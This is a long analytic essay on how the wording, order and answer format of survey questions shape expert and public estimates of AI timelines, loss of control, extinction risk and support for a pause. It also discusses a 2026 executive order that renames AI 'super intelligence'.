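The chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it should be about 30% in 2037. The chance of FAOL in 2037 is 10%, which makes *d* about two thirds. By 2116 the chance of FAOL is 50%, and since the chance of HLMI cannot exceed 100%, *d* can be at most one half. But *d* cannot fall over time, because a disruption that has permanently ended progress by 2037 will still count in 2116, so the explanation is inconsistent. Temporary disruptions would avoid the contradiction, but researchers would still have to think that one was likely within fourteen years. With a more believable *d* of 10%, FAOL would reach 50% when HLMI reaches 56%, probably only a few years after 2047. Giving the instruction to a random half of each group would measure its effect directly.

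Before the FAOL question, respondents predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and predicted a date for it. Someone who has just predicted that machines will not be able to replace diplomats, for example, before 2150 can hardly predict full automation in 2060. Respondents who got the HLMI question were not asked to think of an occupation that would be hard to automate.

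This last difference seems the most promising explanation. It affects what people recall just before they answer, and it sets a minimum for the date. If this explanation is right, the later date is not necessarily the mistaken one, because the definition of HLMI covers "every task" and respondents should have considered the hardest ones. A survey could test this by asking half of the HLMI group to name the last task that machines will master, and asking half of the FAOL group about full automation before any single occupation. If the two dates moved toward each other, question order would explain much of the gap.

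One survey could test all five features by varying each independently. In 2023, the two questions received 2,488 answers, 1,714 on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. With the same total, each feature would be present for about 1,244 respondents and absent for the rest, so no test would need a separate sample. The answer format would also have to be the same for everyone or vary at random, since asking for years rather than probabilities changes the predicted HLMI date too.

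### When a government renames AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

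Under Trump's order, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "AI". It covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition requires no particular breadth or level of ability, so it includes the software that recommends films on Netflix. Fewer than half of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents counted those recommendations as AI. The definition may change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one.

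Usage is mixed for now. Giella found a State Department page that calls an agreement the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". The federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* also applies the new name to older policies, describing a science programme from November 2025 as "SI-for-Science".

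Survey questions that already used "superintelligence" in its older sense are most at risk of being misread. A respondent who has picked up the government's usage may now read a question about banning superintelligence as one about banning ChatGPT. Suppose 63% of people who think of machines beyond human ability want to prevent them, as in the 2023 poll, but only 30% of people who think of today's AI want to prevent it. If a quarter of respondents adopted the government's meaning, support would be about 55%, eight points lower than in 2023, although nobody had changed their mind. The 30% and the quarter are invented for illustration, but a fall like this would look like a real change of opinion. Bryson Gillette's question is less exposed to this problem because it includes a definition of the machine it refers to.

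A poll that switched from "AI" to "super intelligence" would have a different problem, because the new term refers to something that 58% of voters in the Bryson Gillette poll did not want companies to build. The White House chose the label as part of an effort to shift the narrative, according to Lawler (2026) in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*. The term could also become a partisan cue. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", so answers to a question about "super intelligence" might partly measure opinions of Trump, just as answers about the Public Affairs Act partly measured opinions of earlier presidents.

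EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) reports an analysis by CNN's Harry Enten in which the older term, "artificial intelligence", still led "super intelligence" in Google searches in all 50 states. Search counts show which term people type, but not what they would understand by "super intelligence".

Pollsters have also kept asking about "AI". YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) dates from late November. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports a poll from 1 to 5 October, just after the order, in which 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The new name had had only a few days to catch on, so it probably doesn't explain this improvement. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the four-point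 rise in favourable views would also be within the margin of error for a difference between two polls, about 4.4 points.

Pollsters can keep their results comparable over time by asking one random half of a sample about "AI" and the other half about "super intelligence" in the same week, as Pew did when it shortened its wording in 2022. For a question about machines beyond human ability, they need a different comparison, showing half the sample the word alone and the other half the word with a definition. The longer they wait, the harder it will be to find out what the word meant to people before the order.

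## Questions about loss of control, extinction and a pause

Polls about AI that surpasses human ability often ask whether people would stay in control of it. In the Bryson Gillette poll, each voter had to decide what keeping control would mean. Even specialists use "loss of control" to mean more than one thing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) applies the term to advanced AI systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". That covers both systems that resist correction and people who passively hand over control.

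The phrase could also mean that criminals or a few large companies control machines that obey them perfectly, or that individuals lose control personally, for example over what happens to their own data. Recent research contains wording for each of these readings. Hou and colleagues wrote several statements about machines for their 2026 experiment on human-like language. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the written worries of researchers in the London survey under labels, some of which concern who controls AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* describes research on business owners and executives.

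| Reading of "loss of control" | Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A system resists correction | "humans may no longer be able to turn them off" | Statement in Hou and colleagues |
| People gradually come to depend on machines | "Humans may become overly reliant on AI systems for important decisions" | Statement in Hou and colleagues |
| Criminals or firms are in control | "Control of AI by a few dominant actors" | Label for written answers in O'Donovan and colleagues |
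| People or businesses lose control of what is theirs | "full ownership and control over the AI systems, data, and models" | Statement for business leaders, from the Foundation for American Innovation |

Of these four wordings, only the one for business leaders used the word "control", and 86% of them agreed that such control should be a priority. In other studies, researchers introduced the word when summarizing the responses. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) lists "loss of control" among the public's main concerns, and its examples of unease include smart locks and devices that detect emotions. YouGov used an AI interviewer to question more than 1,100 Americans who had opted in, and summarized their view as wanting AI "firmly under human control". A journalist who reads only such summaries can't tell whether people fear a rogue superintelligence or a faulty smart lock.

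Hou's team narrowed the meaning by telling participants to consider only the AI system's behaviour, not its developers' intentions. This excluded criminals and firms. But the team combined several other meanings into one score, and used different statements before and after participants read the text. Beforehand, people judged whether AI can influence opinions, whether humans may rely on it too much and whether it may become harder to override. Afterwards, they judged whether AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, cause harms that humans cannot control or become impossible to turn off. People probably agree more readily that AI influences opinions than that nobody will be able to turn it off. The score could therefore fall without anyone changing their mind, which might have hidden a rise in concern among people who read about catastrophic risks. The comparison between human-like and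 neutral language doesn't have this problem, because both groups judged the same statements.

### Three versions of the extinction question

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues gave three versions of a question about catastrophe to random groups of AI researchers. The general version asked how probable it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general version.

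| Version | Respondents | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Control | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| 100-year | 655 | 41% | 5% |

In one place the paper describes these as the shares who answered "greater than" 10%. That must be a mistake, because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median for the control version would also be above 10%.

Any catastrophe that results from human inability to control AI also results from AI advances, but the general version of the question also covers other routes, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI to engineer a virus. A consistent researcher therefore cannot give the control version a higher probability than the general one. Researchers were randomly assigned a version, so those who got the control version should not have given higher answers overall either. Yet more of them gave at least 10%, and their median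 was twice as high.

A small shift in answers doubled the median from 5% to 10%. Answers in this survey cluster at round numbers, so a change of four percentage points in the share of respondents giving at least 10% was enough to move the median that far.

### How naming a cause can raise an estimate

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which could explain such a reversal. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, called its support *s*, and the judged probability of an event A is

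*P*(A) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(not A))

People who read a general description of an event don't think of every way it could happen, so spelling out one of those ways can add support. Suppose a researcher reads the general version, and their vague worries have a support of 1 and their reasons for reassurance a support of 19. Their estimate is 1/20, or 5%. The version about loss of control might remind the same researcher of arguments that advanced systems would resist shutdown. If support for a catastrophe rises to 2 and support for the alternative falls to 18, the estimate becomes 10%, even though this version describes a narrower event.

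YouGov found a clearer example among the public in April 2023. Early in a poll of 1,000 Americans, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing it, and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also worry about the end of humanity. YouGov calls this a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. The difference for AI is only 3 points, but the 23-point difference for nuclear weapons is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the rise may come from the order of the questions, since people had spent longer thinking about extinction when they were asked about specific causes.

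### Whether the four points are real

The gap between the general and control versions could be chance. The usual test divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p* is the share in both groups combined, about 48%. With 1,321 and 661 respondents, the standard error is 2.4 points, so *z* is 4/2.4, or about 1.7. Significance at the 5% level requires a *z* of at least 1.96, or a gap of about 4.7 points. If the two wordings had the same effect, a gap of four points or more in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The published shares are rounded, so the exact gap could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points. The survey's public data would show whether the gap is significant.

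This test gives no firm evidence that naming the cause raised estimates above those for the general question. But even equal shares would be surprising, because the control version leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Some researchers may think mainly of engineered viruses or dictators, and so would give at least 10% to a catastrophe by any route but less than 10% to one through loss of control. If they made up a tenth of the sample, the control version should have produced 37% without a wording effect, rather than 51%. The margin of error around the observed gap runs from about 1 point lower to 9 points higher for the control version, which excludes a 10-point drop.

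Either researchers think almost all of the risk comes from losing control of AI, or the wording raised their estimates. The wording seems the more likely explanation, because most respondents also took at least one other source of risk seriously. In another part of the survey, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, was a substantial or extreme cause for concern.

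Some researchers may also have misread the control version as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans cannot control advanced AI. That probability can reasonably be higher than the overall probability of extinction, because it assumes the loss of control. In that case, support theory would not be needed to explain the result. A few cognitive interviews about the question's wording could show how common the misreading is.

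The share of researchers giving at least 10% was 6 percentage points lower for the 100-year version than for the general version. This is logically consistent, because a time limit can only make an event less likely. The gap is significant (*z* of about 2.5) but fairly small, so most researchers who gave a substantial probability either expected any catastrophe within a century or already had roughly that period in mind.

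### What "extinction or disempowerment" hides

All three versions join two outcomes. The probability of either one is

*P*(extinction or disempowerment) = *P*(extinction) + *P*(disempowerment without extinction)

A researcher who answers 5% might mean a 4% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that people survive without power, or the reverse. Katja Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. She acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but she sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote about other disasters and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

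The word "disempowerment" raises the same uncertainty about control. If machines took every important decision while people lived in comfort, one researcher might call this permanent and severe disempowerment and another might see it as leisure. They would give different answers even if they expected the same future. A headline that describes the 47% as researchers who see at least a 10% chance of human extinction leaves out disempowerment, which some of them had in mind.

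Existing estimates of extinction alone don't allow a useful comparison with the ESPAI's 5%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, with a margin of error from about 0.5% to 10%. Given that range, extinction could make up nearly all of the 5% or hardly any of it. AI Impacts could estimate its share by asking one random group about extinction alone and another about both outcomes.

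Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, combined outcomes that differ much more from one another. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over five years. "Catastrophic" harm included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. The experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as usual, including a 21.5% chance from "dangerous capabilities".

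A loss of $100 billion is a far smaller disaster than a million deaths, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. Saeri's team warns that its thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The definition of dangerous capabilities also covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance that AI escapes human control either.

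### The greatest worry and the 5% chance

O'Donovan's team asked researchers to answer in their own words the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team classed 3.4% of the 3,718 answers as existential risk and 4.0% as alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). The team presents the existential risk figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy.

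The London figure is the share of people who named extinction as their greatest worry, whereas the ESPAI's median of 5% is a probability of extinction, so the two are compatible but not comparable. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may be almost certain that AI will spread misinformation, and so name misinformation as the greatest worry. If every researcher answered this way, the median probability of extinction would still be 5%, but the share naming it as their greatest worry would be zero.

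Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a similar contrast within a single sample. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war. Yet 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Reported alone, the 4% figure would make the public look unconcerned, and the 22% figure could make AI look like a leading fear.

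When the ESPAI asked researchers to rate their worries, their priorities resembled those in London. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it warranted substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because it has the wrong goals ranked seventh of 11 scenarios by the share of researchers who were extremely concerned. The two surveys may have reached researchers with similar views but asked them about different things.

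The London result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It used 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three. It put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate disempowerment category (1.0%), although the answer describes one of the outcomes in the ESPAI question. It counted an answer saying that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety (1.6%). Adding these two categories to existential risk, alignment and control, and advanced AI (2.0%) gives 12%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one. This total is still a small minority, but it is three and a half times the headline figure.

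Like Pew's question about what "AI" brings to mind, an open question about worries misses the ones people don't think of first. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, about one in five of the people who described how they expected AI to change things over the next five years mentioned lost jobs or wealth going to the technology's owners, by far the most common theme. But when YouGov asked specifically about AI ending the human race, 46% said they were at least somewhat concerned. Change Research's five-year horizon probably made people less likely to mention extinction, but many people also express concern about a danger only once a pollster names it.

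Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" is ambiguous here, since it could mean that people consider extinction likely, think it would be terrible or feel anxious about it. When the organisation asked how much people worried in daily life about negative effects of AI, 72% said only a little or not at all.

### What each team says for its method

O'Donovan's team objects that the ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. The team argues that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and prevents them from describing risk in their own terms.

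Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that every policy on AI already depends on guesses about the future, so it is better to know what informed people guess. She thinks the forecasts are mainly useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and she doesn't claim that they are reliable. She adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction, so for them extinction did not frame the survey from the start.

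Grace's narrower claim is better supported than the O'Donovan team's broader conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. People who named another worry did not say how likely they thought extinction was, apart from a few such as the researcher who wrote of not being worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, which does not suggest that most of them see AI as just another technology. The ESPAI has the opposite weakness, because a 5% estimate from someone who had never considered the matter doesn't show that the person worries about it. A survey that asked the London question first and then the ESPAI question would show how many researchers see a serious chance of extinction but name a different worry.

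### How well experts know the arguments

Researchers may also differ in what they can recall when they read about "human inability to control" AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the claim that intelligent systems will tend to pursue goals like self-preservation whatever their main purpose. Many arguments that AI would resist human control rely on this claim.

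| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser | 77% | 8% |

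The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it, and others had heard the name. People can also know an idea without knowing its technical name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and some become safety researchers. Safety researchers, who know these terms and almost all reject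 the statement, made up about 9% of the sample. If they were a third of those familiar with scalable oversight and none of them agreed, about 23% of the rest of that group would have agreed, and the gap would shrink from 26 points to 18.

Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about dangers from technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed after any of them. This is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. However, only 87 people got past this stage, too few to detect a modest effect, and one short text teaches readers little.

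Two of Field's results could also produce opposite headlines. Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but someone who saw only one of the results would misjudge these experts.

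An earlier survey used wording that was vaguer than the ESPAI's in some respects and more specific in others. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who had published at language-technology conferences whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed and 64% disagreed. The statement sets a lower threshold than extinction, because a nuclear war need not kill everyone. But it covers only catastrophes that result from the decisions of AI systems, which would exclude one caused by a terrorist using a chatbot that followed instructions.

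Although the 36% is close to the 41% who gave at least a 10% chance on the ESPAI's 100-year version, neither figure can be used to confirm the other, because "plausible" has no agreed numerical meaning. One researcher might call a 1% chance plausible, while another might reserve the word for something that could easily happen. Asking the same people for a probability as well would show what chances they consider plausible.

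### Three ways to ask about a pause

A policy question can also influence answers, for example by giving the arguments for only one side. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in developing certain AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In total, 69% supported a pause, and critics suspected that the introduction had inflated this figure.

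YouGov tested this a few days later by randomly assigning 1,000 people to one of three versions of the question. One had only the question about the pause, one repeated the original introduction, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that had enormous benefits. Rethink Priorities then ran its own version, in which respondents read that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose.

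| Poll, April 2023 | Introduction | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First YouGov poll | Letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| Second YouGov poll | None | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Second YouGov poll | Letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| Second YouGov poll | Letter, its fears and critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | Leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |

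YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. The three random groups were within four points of each other, and Rethink Priorities puts them even closer, giving the lowest figure as 58% rather than 57%. But with about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7.5 points, so the test could easily have missed an effect of five points. All three groups had also just answered questions about AI ending the human race, so a reminder of "profound risks" may have added little. A fairer test would ask about the pause first.

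The original wording got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second. This 8-point difference is larger than any between the three versions, and wording cannot explain it. The letter was fresher in the news on 3 April, and the two polls had different samples and earlier questions.

Rethink Priorities attributes its lower support for a pause to its more neutral introduction. This is doubtful, because mentioning critics in YouGov's balanced version lowered support by only one point. The neutral answer option is a more likely cause, since some people who chose it might otherwise have leaned towards a pause, as seems to have happened in the two 2023 polls with 56% and 80% support.

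The finding that wording mattered little applies only to the introduction. All of these versions proposed a similar pause on some kinds of AI development, with no sacrifice that respondents could easily picture. The versions did not vary how long the pause would last, who would enforce it or what people would have to give up. Support might drop much further if the question described a ten-year halt that delayed new medicines.

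## How the answer format changes estimates of dates and risks

The ESPAI asks about dates in two answer formats, whereas its three extinction questions differ by only a few words. In the fixed-probability format, Grace and colleagues gave researchers three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for an event to become that likely. In the fixed-years format, they gave three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the event was by each. They randomly assigned each researcher one format to use throughout.

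The estimated date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 17 years away among researchers who had to name years and 34 years away among those who had to give probabilities. The format should make no difference to a researcher with a settled view of how the chance of HLMI rises over time, because both formats record three points on the same curve.

### The answers before any processing

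Both figures come from curves that the team fitted and averaged, so the processing could conceivably have produced the difference. Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the medians of the answers researchers typed.

| Asked for a year | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
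| 50% chance of HLMI | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

At 20 years, one group gives a 50% chance and the other 30%, so the effect is in the answers themselves. It also appears on narrower questions, such as when machines could replace retail salespeople. Half of the researchers asked for probabilities put the chance of this by 2043 at 50% or less, while only about 15% of those asked for years put the 50% point at 2043 or later.

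Nobody has established why. One possibility is that respondents take the dates they are given as a hint about when the event is likely and spread their probabilities across them. The fixed-probability format also requires respondents to give a date by which HLMI is 90% likely, which presupposes that it will happen. A researcher who doubts that it ever will can enter 0% three times in the other format, but in this one has to enter an enormous number of years or settle for a smaller one. Some did enter enormous numbers, and the mean answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years.

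*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, found the same pattern. According to the paper, recent surveys on HLMI had fixed the probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting fixed the years, and there was no clear guidance on which gives more accurate predictions. If HLMI arrives early, the fixed-probability answers will have been closer, but so will those from any other method that produces early dates. The 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey offer a fairer test, because AI will learn to do some of them later than researchers expected and others sooner.

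Until someone runs that test, the published date of 2047 is best read as a blend of two answers. The fixed-probability format alone would have given about 2040, and the fixed-years format alone about 2057. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. The drop is more reliable than the date, because the survey used both formats in both years, and even the fixed-years answer from 2023 was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 2060.

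### From three answers to a curve

To combine the formats, the team needs each researcher's probability for every year. Each researcher gave only three answers, so the team fits a curve to them. For example, a researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. This person expects HLMI fairly soon but thinks it could prove very hard.

The team uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves with one adjustable number for shape and one for time scale. Writing *F*(*t*) for the curve's probability at *t* years, it picks the curve that makes this sum as small as possible:

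(0.1 − *F*(10))² + (0.5 − *F*(20))² + (0.9 − *F*(100))²

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. The best fit here has a shape of about 4.5 and a scale of about 4.8 years. It passes almost exactly through the first two points but reaches 90% after 35 years instead of 100. At year 100 it leaves a chance of about 4 in a million that HLMI has not arrived, whereas the researcher said 10%. It is still the best fit because an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a slower curve would miss the other two points by more.

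Adamczewski found real cases like this one. In one, a respondent gave 90% by 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor, and prefers his own curves, which use a proprietary method and pass through all three points. However, replacing the gamma curves hardly changes the combined forecast. Most researchers' answers fit a gamma curve reasonably well. For someone who gave the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve through the 20-year point reaches 10% after 4.9 years and 90% after about 53.

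### Averaging the curves

How the curves are combined matters much more. Grace's team takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. If three researchers give HLMI chances of 5%, 30% and 95% by 2047, the mean is 43% and the median is 30%. If the same three give 20%, 90% and 100% by 2100, the mean is 70% and the median is 90%. In this example the median starts lower than the mean and ends higher, and Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he compared.

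Averaging the years would not give a useful estimate, because a few very large answers distort the mean. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer for the 50% point was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
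| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of Adamczewski's curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published date is 2116, but Adamczewski's own summary table has 2110. The last column shows how much the method can change the dates. Adding the later FAOL forecasts should delay the 80% date for HLMI, but the pooled version reaches 80% seven years sooner because the median ignores how far away the most doubtful researchers' dates are. Adamczewski says he chose the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

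He pools the two questions, despite the 69-year gap between them, because readers tend to pick one. Of seven academic articles he found that cited either date, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL. That is a real problem, but the pooled date of 2073 doesn't correspond to any question respondents were asked, and it hides a disagreement that readers should know about. His other recommendation, to quote two points on the curve rather than one year and show how far individuals differ, is easier to accept. For automation by 2048, the middle half of his pooled forecasts ranges from 1% to 60%.

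The mean also changes little when a very small probability becomes even smaller. Adamczewski points out that if one forecaster says 10% and another lowers their forecast from 1% to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. This is a minor problem for dates, but for the risk of extinction it matters a good deal whether people who give a small percentage mean something even smaller.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

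In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 members of the public through Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for studies. Williams, writing with the institute, describes them as college graduates "largely from the UK and US", so they were not a cross-section of any country.

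The institute first asked respondents for percentages. Later it went back to the same pool and gave ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave the risk as "1-in-X" by filling in X. The table gives the median answers from the institute's 2023 report.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, percentage | Public, odds with examples |
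|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The much-quoted ratio of 750,000 is 5% divided by 1 in 15 million, which are both estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause. The ratio for extinction caused by AI is 600,000. Writers who give 5% as the estimate for AI have used the figure for any cause by mistake.

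Asking for percentages doesn't produce one stable answer either. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites its earlier survey, in which Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%, compared with 2% in the institute's sample.

### Separating the odds from the examples

The second survey changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so the ratio cannot be attributed to either change alone. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have guessed that the institute thought their first answers were too high.

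The odds format could lower answers by itself. Respondents who type whole percentages can choose from 98 values between 1% and 100%, but none between 0% and 1%. With whole numbers in "1-in-X", they can enter a risk as small as they like, but nothing between 50% and 100%. Survey instructions seldom help with low probabilities. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explained to respondents what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, but described values between 0% and 50% only as meaning that the event is more likely not to occur.

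The best evidence on the two changes comes from everyday hazards. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which people estimated unlikely dangers on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing people the probabilities of other risks did not weaken this effect. Those comparisons did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Both changes therefore probably affected the estimates in the institute's survey, but the experiments used hazards with known death rates, so they cannot show how much each change would matter for estimates of extinction.

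In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up to Rodriguez and Harris (2024). When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you have mentioned", in which case their number came from the list. Karger doesn't know whether such people are bad at estimating or just want to convey that the risk is very low.

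People can use percentages just as loosely. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented herself as an optimist about the risk of extinction from AI and put that risk at about 15%.

Examples can also improve an estimate. During the conversation with Karger, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the lightning figure, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because Rodriguez knew something about both dangers, but few people have any such basis for comparing lightning with human extinction.

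### What researchers mean by 5%

The public's 5% happens to equal the ESPAI's median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If people who say 5% will say 1 in 15 million when asked differently, AI researchers might too, and the survey's best-known result would then be due to the percentage format. Katja Grace responds to this concern in the AI Impacts FAQ.

Grace first replies that someone who believes in a risk of 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good argument against rounding, but people may also enter 5% to mean "small, but not nothing", as Khan apparently did with 15%. And the median in the institute's survey made the jump that Grace finds hard to picture, though only the individual answers can show whether many people made it. If nearly everyone who had first answered below 5% moved to 1 in 15 million or less,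 the median could fall that far even if the other half of the sample hardly changed their answers.

Grace also argues that many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too had been confused and meant tiny numbers. This is persuasive for the high answers. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for small fractions of a percent, but notes that this would not affect the median.

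However, it would leave the median open to error. Suppose the 42% of researchers who gave an extremely bad long-run outcome less than a 5% chance all meant a minuscule chance. If one in seven of the other 58% did too, more than half of the intended answers would be minuscule, and so would their median. The share of researchers who see a substantial risk is much less sensitive to such errors. If one in seven of the 47% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment really meant a minuscule chance, the share would still be about 40%.

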